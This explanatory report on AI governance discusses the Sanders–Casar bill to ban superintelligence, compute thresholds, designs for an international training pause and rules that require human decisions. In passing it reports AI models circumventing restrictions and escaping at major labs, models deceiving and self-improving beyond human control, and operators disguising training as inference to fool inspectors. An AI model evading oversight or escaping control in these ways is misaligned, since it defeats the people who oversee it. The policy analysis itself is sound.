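The later wording is much narrower, and current models probably fall outside it if "human" means a skilled professional. But the press release does not specify which humans to compare models with. Suppose officials test Heron in 20 fields, and it beats the average adult in 15, the average professional in eight and the best living expert in two. Heron exceeds human performance in most fields only by the first comparison, so whether its makers could go to prison would depend only on which comparison officials used.

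The choice of test also matters. The Remote Labor Index, published in October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on real freelance-style projects such as architecture, product design and video game development. The best agent at the time could automate only 2.5 per cent of them, although agents already scored highly on narrower tests. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but a court would still have to decide whether exam questions or finished projects measure "cognitive performance".

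Casar and Sanders also define superintelligence by the harm it could do. Their early version included AI with "sufficient capabilities" to disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The press release sensibly omits "undermining", since an ordinary chatbot that writes convincing propaganda could arguably undermine a government.

An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, defines the same term more narrowly. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, such a system can work by itself for long periods, is at least as good as people at most kinds of thinking, and may be able to alter itself to escape human control. If a model had to meet all these conditions, a highly capable chatbot that could not act alone would be exempt. The bill's consequences also differ, since Congress.wiki's text directs a federal programme to develop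 options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including nationalisation, if it seems likely to arise. The programme would study the problem first and leave the choice to Congress.

Whichever definition Congress chose, the list of precursor characteristics could catch products that people already use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. In the press release, the sponsors do warn that AI models can already circumvent restrictions to hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research to build smarter AI. Nearly any chatbot can also deceive if a user asks it to play a liar.

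The sponsors may intend a milder outcome. They want the department to supervise the "removal" of dangerous capabilities and reserve destruction for superintelligence, so a model with a precursor characteristic might be usable again once the capability was removed. But removing a capability usually means retraining the model, which the pause would forbid until the department was running, unless the law made an exception.

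### Which models pass the compute threshold

A threshold of 10^25 operations avoids arguments about how to define intelligence, but it covers models that nobody now considers especially dangerous. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train and that Grok 4, which Musk's company released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. By June 2025 Epoch had counted more than 30 models at GPT-4's scale. The table compares GPT-4 and Grok 4 with two models whose developers published enough information to calculate the total.

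| Model | Training operations | Above 10^25, the Act's pause | Above 10^26, California's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | about 3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | about 2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | about 4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | about 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Training Grok 4 took about 25 times as much computation as training GPT-4 and about 50 times the pause's threshold of 10^25 operations. California's threshold falls between the two models, so its law would not cover a model like GPT-4. A legislator who wanted to stop the most advanced work without restricting older models would need a threshold well above 10^25.

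Each year, as chips become faster and cheaper, more companies can reach the lower threshold of 10^25 operations. A well-funded start-up could run a cluster of 1,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, which would pass that threshold in 116 days but need more than three years to reach 10^26. The European Union also uses 10^25, but as a trigger for duties to notify and assess, whereas the American bill would stop the work. A threshold that suits those duties may be too low for a ban on training.

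Because Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a university could also fine-tune its own copy during the pause. That would count as modifying a covered system, even if the work took only an afternoon. The government would struggle to detect it, and would find it hard to explain what danger the law had prevented by forbidding it.

The threshold would also miss some strong models. DeepSeek built R1, which rivalled the best American models in early 2025, on DeepSeek-V3. Engineers estimate the number of operations used in training by multiplying a model's active parameters by its training tokens (pieces of text), then by six. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. An American company with equally efficient methods could have built that model during the pause.

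To correct for this, the department could use the annual adjustment to lower the threshold as developers learn to build capable models with fewer resources, which would bring in more small companies. It could also raise the threshold to release older models from the pause. The Standard does not report a rule for deciding which to do.

### The supporters' case

Sanders told reporters that if AI companies' leaders acknowledge they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. The bill's sponsors cite the escapes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as evidence. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar stresses that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, which could leave people with less and less say in what new models are like.

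Sanders' office also complained that companies that had promised to pause if they lost control had taken no "meaningful steps" toward pausing. That was unfair even in early September, because OpenAI had already paused some reinforcement learning and held back its largest run. But the companies had decided for themselves when to resume, which supports the sponsors' wider argument for a law.

The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports statements supporting the bill from two people who work at AI companies. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said he expects an "existential catastrophe" to be the most likely outcome of the current path.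 Both went much further than the AI company employees who signed the July letter, which asked only for the means to slow down. No published count shows how many of their colleagues share their view.

A compulsory pause would also solve a problem the companies say they cannot solve alone. Hassabis said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. A U.S. statute could require all American companies to pause, without the antitrust risk of an agreement between them, but it could not make other countries pause.

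### Objections and replies

Vagueness is most serious where prison is possible. American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, and "exceeds human cognitive performance" tells a developer little about what is forbidden. The recklessness requirement helps somewhat, because a prosecutor would usually have to show that the accused knew of a substantial risk and ignored it. It would be better for the department to publish a list of tests and scores before anyone faced punishment. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would still have to decide when improvements across many abilities had gone too far, but they could at least announce that decision in advance.

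Other opponents object to a domestic pause without an international agreement because American companies might move their training abroad, or foreign ones might overtake them. Casar replied that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". This is a good argument for compulsory rules, but it doesn't address the concern about foreign competitors.

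The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls against the development of superintelligence abroad. Relocation would also be slow, because a company that wanted to train a frontier model in another country would need a large data centre there, filled mostly with chips that American export rules cover. Some companies already have sites abroad, so Congress would need to state explicitly that the pause applies to an American company's training wherever it happens. Stopping foreign developers would be harder, because it would require other governments to cooperate.

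Critics also worry about lost benefits. Casar, who is enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs, replies that the bill would not pause all AI. Hospitals and laboratories could keep using released models, and developers could train smaller specialised ones, for example to predict the shapes of proteins. But a research hospital that wanted to adapt a large released model to its own patients would have to wait, even though its work adds little to the danger that worries the sponsors.

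The permanent ban would do more harm if superintelligence turned out to be both safe and useful. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he could accept a temporary pause, perhaps of several years. But he opposes the bill because its ban is permanent and unilateral (Marcus, 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). He was responding to the first, broader summary of the bill, but the ban in the later version is also permanent.

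Congress could repeal a "permanent" ban, but repeal is difficult. The signatories of the 2025 statement had already proposed a prohibition that would partly satisfy Marcus, since it would end once scientists broadly agree that continuing is safe and the public supports it. The sponsors could adopt those conditions without allowing anyone to build superintelligence sooner than they would like. They might also win over groups such as the Alliance for Secure AI, whose chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised them for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

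### Prospects after the November elections

In September, when Republicans controlled Congress, the Los Angeles Times said the bill was unlikely to pass. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. The next day Rep. Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the bill's original House sponsors, said a pause, regulation and a ban on superintelligence should top the party's agenda "on day 1".

Victory would not give the Democrats enough Senate votes to pass an AI bill alone. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, puts them at 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 of the 435 House seats. They would need 60 senators to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. Wiblin thinks this is probably achievable for some AI bill, because several Republican senators already want action and voters of both parties have similar views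 on AI. By his figures, 67 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent think it is advancing too slowly.

President Trump could then veto the bill. He told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", though he was using the word as a new name for AI in general. Overriding the veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted for the bill, supporters would need at least 11 more senators and about 40 more representatives. Many Democrats might not vote for it, because they could oppose Trump on AI without wanting to dissolve companies or imprison engineers.

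Wiblin expects narrower measures to do better, such as whistleblower protections, mandatory incident reporting and security rules for model weights. Democrats could attach some of them to spending or defence bills that a president is reluctant to veto. A majority could also call company staff to testify under oath about how much computing power their current training runs use, which would help Congress choose a threshold.

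Another serious accident could change how legislators vote. Wiblin predicts that after such an accident, campaigners would rally around the slogan "ban superintelligence" because it is easy to explain, and many legislators new to the subject would suddenly have to decide. Congress might then pass whatever text was ready. Sanders plans to revive his bill in January, when the new Congress convenes. Bills from the old Congress will have lapsed, so he and Casar will have to file it again, and they could revise it to specify which human a model must surpass and what repairs a company may make during the pause.

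## Halting training worldwide while allowing existing models to run

The Sanders–Casar bill would pause training in the United States but could not stop it abroad. Two groups of researchers have designed halts for the United States and China to adopt together. In October 2026, more than two dozen academics proposed a "hardwired pause" that would work mainly by changing the kind of chips that factories make. A year earlier, the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published a draft international agreement that would also forbid some research. Both designs would let people keep using existing models if inspectors could confirm that nobody was secretly training new ones on the same chips.

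### How training differs from running a model

When someone asks Heron a question, chips combine the numbers that represent the question with Heron's weights, layer by layer, and produce an answer one piece of text at a time. The weights stay the same. Training starts with the same forward calculation, then works backward through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to any error, and adjusts the weights accordingly. For each piece of training text, engineers count six operations per weight, two for the forward calculation and four for the backward one.

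Training also requires thousands of chips to continually exchange their corrections. Inference is limited by how quickly a chip can fetch the weights from memory for each new piece of text, according to AI Central's *Cerebras*. A designer can therefore build a chip that is good at inference but poor at training.

The inference chips now on the market would not satisfy a treaty, because their makers specialised them for speed and had no reason to prevent training. Reading a long prompt, which is part of inference, takes heavy parallel arithmetic, as training does. Techzine's *Cerebras partnership breathes new life into AWS Trainium* reports that Amazon's Trainium chip, which was built for training, turned out to be very good at reading prompts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that users could probably repurpose some current inference chips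 for training without much effort. A treaty would need chips deliberately designed to be bad at training, which the same work rates as moderately feasible and one to four years away.

### The hardwired pause

William Fithian, a statistician, and Wesley Holliday, a philosopher, both at the University of California, Berkeley, described their group's plan in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. With the economist Barry Eichengreen, they also summarised it in an essay that appeared in Mint. The pause would last perhaps ten years and has four parts:

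1. **Stop making training-capable chips.** The governments that control the supply chain halt production of the chips that companies use to train frontier models.
2. **Make inference-only chips.** Factories switch to chips that run approved models quickly but are impractical for training.
3. **Register and retire the old stock.** Countries find the training-capable chips that already exist, check that nobody is training frontier models on them, and phase them out as the new chips arrive.
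4. **Allow supervised science.** Researchers might still use training-capable chips at internationally governed "scientific preserves", for declared work that others can inspect.

Only the second part is "hardwired", and it would take effect last. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that new hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and even longer to replace the hardware already in use. In its first years, the pause would depend on people monitoring the old chips.

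Holliday says designers could make the new chips run only models that have passed safety standards. The strictest way to do this is to build one model into the chip. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes how Taalas, a Toronto start-up, has done this with a small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The factory etches the model's eight billion weights into the circuits, so the chip can never load another model. Taalas claims the chip produces about 17,000 pieces of text a second for each user while drawing about 200 watts, but nobody had independently tested this when the article appeared.

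At the same density, a frontier model with a trillion weights would fill about 125 such chips. AI companies replace their best models so often that they now have little reason to order these chips. A pause would remove that problem because the same model would stay current for years.

The Taalas chip also has some rewritable memory, part of which can hold adapters. These are small sets of extra weights that fine-tune the model. Adapters would let a developer fix a fault in a model it could no longer retrain. They would also let someone improve the model without permission, so a treaty might require the chip to accept only adapters that inspectors had approved.

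### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would stop work toward superintelligence until development can continue without catastrophic risk, while preserving access to current, safe AI applications. The draft sets its training limits in operations:

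- **Above 10^24:** no one may train the model. For further training of an existing model, the limit is 10^23.
- **Between 10^22 and 10^24:** the country reports the run to the agreement's technical body before it starts, and the body can review and monitor it.
- **Below 10^22:** training is allowed without a report.

The draft would ban training runs starting at a tenth of the computation threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. It would even have stopped DeepSeek-V3, which took about three times as much computation as the draft allows. A lower limit for further training of existing models would keep a company from making a large model much more capable through reinforcement learning.

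Owners of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would also have to move the chips into monitored facilities. This rule supports the training ban because 16 chips would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations, if each sustains 10^15 operations a second, the round figure used earlier. But they would need only a week to reach 10^22, so inspectors could easily miss a run that its owner should have reported.

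The draft restricts research as well as large training runs. Scher and colleagues want to stop research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Article VIII of a related draft treaty, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, a book by two of MIRI's leaders, lists the kinds of work the treaty would restrict.

The list begins with better methods for creating frontier models, including those that only save computation, because the savings would let a legal training run produce a model that once required an illegal run. It also includes methods for training on scattered or consumer hardware, which could move training out of the monitored facilities. It covers approaches to AI other than machine learning, because a limit on training might not apply to them, and advances in making AI chips, because faster chips reach any limit sooner.

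A ban on research into better training methods is much harder to enforce than a limit on training. A hundred thousand chips take up a vast building, but a researcher can write down a better training method in a notebook, and may have been trying to make models safer or cheaper to run. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the treaty proposal, Aaron Scher acknowledged that it is difficult to tell benign AI work from dangerous work. A broad ban would also prevent useful research that poses little danger. Without any ban, though, limits on training would weaken each year as methods improved.

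### How long a limit on computation can last

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year. The plausible range is five to 14 months per halving, or a yearly gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times.

If training efficiency triples each year, then after four years a fixed limit on computation permits a model that once needed 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 times as much. The table applies the same arithmetic to a training run that takes 100,000 chips five months today, roughly what Fithian estimates for Astra, to show how many of the same chips could later train an equally capable model in five months.

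| Yearly gain | Chips needed after 4 years | Chips needed after 10 years | Time until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | about 19,800 | about 1,700 | about 22 years |
| 2 times | 6,250 | about 100 | about 13 years |
| 3 times | about 1,200 | about 2 | about 8 years |

A ten-year pause looks sustainable in the first row and hopeless in the last, where two unregistered chips could do the work of today's largest data centres. The length of the hardwired pause depends partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly during a halt, because researchers could no longer try their ideas in frontier-scale runs. The best argument for MIRI's research ban is that if restrictions on research cut the yearly gain from three times to 1.5, they would delay the day when 16 chips could match today's largest data centres by about 14 years.

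A secret copy of Astra would also change little while everyone was legally using the original, so an evader would want a better model. If that model took ten times Astra's computation, a threefold yearly gain would bring it within reach about two years after the copy.

Allowing existing models to run makes a halt on training less effective, since companies already use these models for AI research. Thousands of copies could search for more efficient training methods throughout the pause. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) therefore lists the power to limit inference among those that authorities may need, for example to prevent uncontrolled automated research. A treaty could let existing models answer customers but not design training methods, though someone would then have to monitor what the models were doing.

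Existing models can also become more useful without further training. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that requires 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass may require only 10^24 if the model samples many answers or reasons for longer. Cheap inference chips would make this easier on a large scale.

### Controlling new chips and finding old ones

Governments could stop the supply of new chips fairly quickly, because so few companies make the essential parts. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. ASML depends on one German company, Zeiss, for mirrors. Each ASML machine travels in containers on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. *How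 to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody could now build a secret factory for frontier AI chips, because the plant would be too large and complex.

A government would also struggle to speed up chip production in secret, since even commercial buyers with vast budgets cannot do so. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) found that production was already limiting how fast companies could add computing power, and that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build.

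The chips already in use are a harder problem. Fithian argues that owners leave a long paper trail, since a business that buys $10 million of computer equipment wants the tax deduction. Those records help to find chips with honest owners, but are less useful for finding smuggled chips or chips that a government hides. If the world had ten million training-capable chips, a census that missed 1 per cent would leave 100,000 unregistered, enough for another Astra.

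The chips' owner would still have to bring them together, power them and run them for months. Fithian estimates that training Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips at the Stargate data centre in Texas, a site larger than Central Park. Anyone secretly training a model at a known data centre of that size would have to convince everyone that it was being used for something else. Fithian also says that all of China has less computing hardware than OpenAI, which makes a secret Chinese project at the frontier unlikely for now.

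However, developers can split training across distant sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models with up to ten billion parameters on chips on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. Those models are tiny by frontier standards, but the method weakens proposals that would prevent large training runs by limiting how fast chips can communicate with each other.

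In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) think governments could, within about a year, start checking where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They designed these checks for American export controls and suggest the same methods could later help monitor an international agreement.

### Telling reinforcement learning from inference

Data centres that serve customers and those that train models by reinforcement learning do much of the same work, because every attempt at a training task is inference. A dishonest operator could run millions of attempts that look like customer requests, save them, and send the best ones to a smaller group of chips that updates the weights.

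Chips with one model etched into them would make training harder, because the operator could not load the updated model for the next round of attempts. Operators could get around this restriction with adapters. The etched chips would also not help inspectors until the old chips were gone.

The author of *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* would trust checks on inference to slow training substantially if they met at least one of three standards:

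- Chips prove how they used more than 95 per cent of their computation or memory.
- Operators wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, which would destroy unfinished training.
- Inspectors recompute the outputs that leave a data centre, so that less than 0.01 per cent of the channel's capacity could carry hidden data.

The author knew of no prototype that met any of them. Fithian likewise says the verification tools are still in development and will take time to become reliable.

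If the two governments signed before the tools were ready, they might not trust each other's data centres. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes two options for that case. Each government could let the other see everything its chips were running, which would expose commercial and military secrets. As a last resort, both could disconnect their chips and let each other's inspectors confirm that the power was off, but people would then lose access to the existing models that both designs are meant to preserve.

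One country could start with a cruder rule. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that during a temporary pause, the government could require companies to spend all their computing power on inference, for example by setting a minimum amount that must serve outside customers. Inspectors could compare a company's sales with its capacity, which is easier than working out what each chip is calculating. A rival government would want more proof if it suspected the company of reporting fake customers.

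### Time to respond to a secret project

An agreement has to reveal a violation early enough for the other side to respond, but it does not need to make cheating impossible. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this with a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stops and the follower secretly carries on, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes.

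Gan assumes that both sides keep adding computing power during the pause, doubling it every six months. A follower that cheated later would therefore have more chips to use, and after two years it would need only 5.74 months to catch up. As the time to respond shrinks, the two countries have to pay for more intensive monitoring. In Gan's example, after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Gan calls these numbers illustrative.

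The hardwired pause would remove much of the pressure in Gan's model, because the stock of chips that can train models would shrink instead of doubling. Better algorithms would still reduce the time available to respond.

The capability level at which countries pause also affects how much warning they get if one of them cheats. *AI breakout time* borrows a term from the Iran nuclear deal for the time a cheater needs to reach a dangerous capability. Each new model speeds up work on the next, so the last fifth of the way takes less time than the fifth before it, and a pause at a higher level gives less warning. This counts against the AI Futures Project's Plan A. According to Gan, the United States and China would agree under that plan to cooperate in 2029, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. MIRI's draft would stop training well below today's frontier, which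 gives more warning but requires governments to give up more, long before most of them feel in danger.

Ending a halt could also be dangerous, because countries that had spent years collecting unused chips could train far more powerful models within months. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a 12-month pause during which computing power keeps growing. In this scenario, a pause at the start of rapid AI progress lowers total risk, but one that begins after about month 13 raises it, because people spend the extra year living with a more dangerous model. This result assumes that risk rises only in proportion to the speed of progress. If very fast progress is disproportionately dangerous, even an early pause could do harm. Phasing out chips that can train models would reduce the danger of a sudden jump, because companies could not switch a decade's worth of inference chips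 to training as soon as the pause ended.

### Lost benefits and enforcement

A ten-year halt could delay medicines and other discoveries that depend on better models, though the loss would be smaller than it first appears. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that current models could drive years of innovation and growth if companies built enough data centres to use them. Small specialised models would remain legal under MIRI's limits, and the scientific preserves might allow some larger ones. But patients would have to wait longer for any cure that the next general model would have helped to find, and nobody can say how many patients that would affect.

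Customers might also pay more. Eichengreen and his co-authors concede that the developers of today's frontier models could become "privileged monopolists", because nobody could train a competing model. Governments would have to regulate these developers' prices or make them license their models to others.

Neither plan offers an easy way to force a major power to comply. In his talk, Scher discussed penalties ranging from sanctions to the destruction of infrastructure. A coalition might threaten a small country this way, but bombing a data centre in China or the United States could start a nuclear war. Fithian says imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than getting its agreement, although cutting off equipment could slow it down a lot. If one of the two main powers cheated, the penalty would mostly be that the other resumed training.

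*AI pause will likely backfire* objects that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would unacceptably increase the risk of permanent worldwide tyranny. This objection applies more strongly to MIRI's draft than to the hardwired pause, because policing research means watching what scientists study and publish, while counting chips in large data centres intrudes on a few companies. Even chip controls would become more intrusive as training became more efficient, because inspectors would have to look for smaller clusters.

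Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He is right that it is infeasible for now. The US and Chinese governments both reject a slowdown, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist. The technical obstacles are smaller, and governments could work on them before agreeing to any halt. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* says that political will might change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world. Holliday expects such a change if AI-enabled cyberattacks cripple important infrastructure.

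The case against a pause depends mostly on whether companies can learn to control more capable models while building them. Amodei believes they can, in which case a ten-year halt would waste years of progress. If MIRI is right, today's models already provide most of the benefits people can safely have, and the money spent on inspectors and new chips would be small compared with the harm it could prevent.

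## Rules that let AI advise but not decide

Even if every country stopped training new models, employers, banks and armies could still use existing ones to make decisions about people. Some rules restrict this use by requiring a person to make certain decisions, or at least to check them. They don't limit which models companies can develop or sell. Officials wrote several of these rules with simpler systems in mind, such as credit scores and missile defences, but the rules can also apply to a frontier model such as Heron when a bank or an employer uses it.

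### Firing decisions in California

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* reports that one in four managers use AI "often or all the time" to help choose whom to lay off.

The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers software that produces a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, to assist or replace human judgement. An employer may not rely solely on such a system to discipline or fire an employee. An employer that relies primarily on the system must have a person corroborate the decision, and cannot use the output if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or cannot corroborate it. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on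 the system and, if asked, describe the employee's data that the system used.

National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer checks the employee's file and finds that the absences were protected leave, so the employer cannot use the flag.

The reviewer might not look at the file, though, because the law lets them corroborate a decision with the same data the system used. Rereading the timecards would reveal a miscount but not the reason for an absence. Earlier versions of the bill required an "independent investigation" by a human reviewer, according to analyses by the California Legislature. In one version, that duty applied even if the system had only assisted the decision.

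The law also leaves "primarily relies" undefined, and National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* predicts that this will lead to litigation. An employer could say that Heron's recommendation was one of several factors and skip both the human check and the notice. But under the law, once someone shows that the employer used such a system for a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules.

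SB 947 does not require the reviewer to have enough time, any training, or the authority to overrule the system. California's privacy regulations come closer, because they count a person as involved only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision (Faegre Drinker, 2025). SB 947 leaves these regulations in force for businesses that the state's consumer privacy law covers.

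Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025, complaining that it required notices from businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). That bill also covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*), all of which the 2026 law leaves out. Business groups had objected that the 2025 bill would make contractors more expensive for small firms (Law360, *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*). Legislators also removed a provision that would have let workers sue, as successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors will enforce the law instead. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, although a court can also award punitive damages.

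Checking each decision separately can also miss a problem with the whole set. Suppose Heron reviews the records of 1,000 employees and flags 20 for lateness. A manager checks all 20 and confirms that each was often late. But the manager would not learn that 60 others were late just as often, or that Heron had mostly picked people who had taken medical leave. Meta employees have made a similar complaint about AI tools used to choose people for layoffs, according to Engadget.

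### Credit scores and Article 22

The European Union has had a broader rule since 2018. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, is authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or has the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

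A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having its software advise and someone else decide. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, considered this arrangement in December 2023 in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), case C-634/21. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her what her score was and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

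OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ then appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which saw a gap in the law if SCHUFA was right that only the lender had made a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain how it had produced the score, and the lender could not, because it had not calculated the score. The court asked the CJEU whether the score itself could be an automated decision.

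The CJEU went through Article 22's three conditions:

- **A decision.** The judges read this word broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
- **Solely automated processing.** SCHUFA's software had produced the score automatically from personal data.
- **A significant effect.** The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applied to a bank for a loan, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

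The CJEU therefore ruled that a credit agency makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which the recipient "draws strongly" in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. If the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision, companies could get around Article 22. The ruling meant that SCHUFA's scoring was prohibited unless an exception applied. Michalsons notes that the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provided a valid one.

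After this ruling, calling an output a "recommendation" does not make it advice. Boardman and Lölfing point out in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that the duties fall on the agency that produces the score. Whether the score counts as an automated decision depends on how recipients behave, which Verfassungsblog (2023) describes as a factual finding. The same score could therefore be an automated decision at one bank and advice at another.

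The CJEU gave no percentage for "strongly", and a percentage alone would not show how strongly a bank relies on the scores. A bank that checks every score carefully and agrees with 95 per cent of them has the same agreement rate as a bank that checks nothing and overrules one in 20 at random. To tell them apart, someone would have to see what each bank does when the score is wrong.

A decision can still fall under Article 22 when a person is involved. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's decisions to deactivate the accounts of drivers its software had flagged for suspected fraud. Uber said staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic.

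The CJEU partly closed the gap over explanations in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the check had actually used her data, and that a complex formula was not enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

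Article 22 may soon change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus package, and EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, criticised them in *The Digital Omnibus* for weakening the article. National governments have resisted, and a compromise text described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions. An explanatory passage would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make the contract exception easier to use in lending, for example, where a person could decide almost any application.

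The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members agree on their own position, The Brussels Times reports in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing article applies until both sides agree on a text.

### Recommending a target and firing a weapon

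The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons with autonomous functions to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It permits weapons that select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them, although people often think it requires a person to approve every shot. The directive calls these weapons autonomous, and calls weapons semi-autonomous if they attack only targets that an operator has selected.

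Senior officials must generally approve a new autonomous weapon before the department develops it and again before the armed forces use it. The directive exempts some systems from this review, including supervised defences that protect ships and bases from incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. Because "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, a commander might exercise human judgement by deciding where and for how long to switch a weapon on, and leave individual shots to the machine.

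Software that recommends targets is usually not a weapon, so it falls largely outside these rules. An officer reads the recommendation, and someone else may fire an ordinary missile hours later. But if the officer accepts nearly every recommendation, the software has in effect chosen the target, much as SCHUFA's score determined whether the loan was granted.

Yuval Abraham (2024) reported a case of this kind in *'Lavender'*, for +972 Magazine. Israeli intelligence officers told him that software called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man, although the army knew the software was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli military disputed this and said analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers' account is right, a rule requiring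 a person to fire the weapon would have changed nothing.

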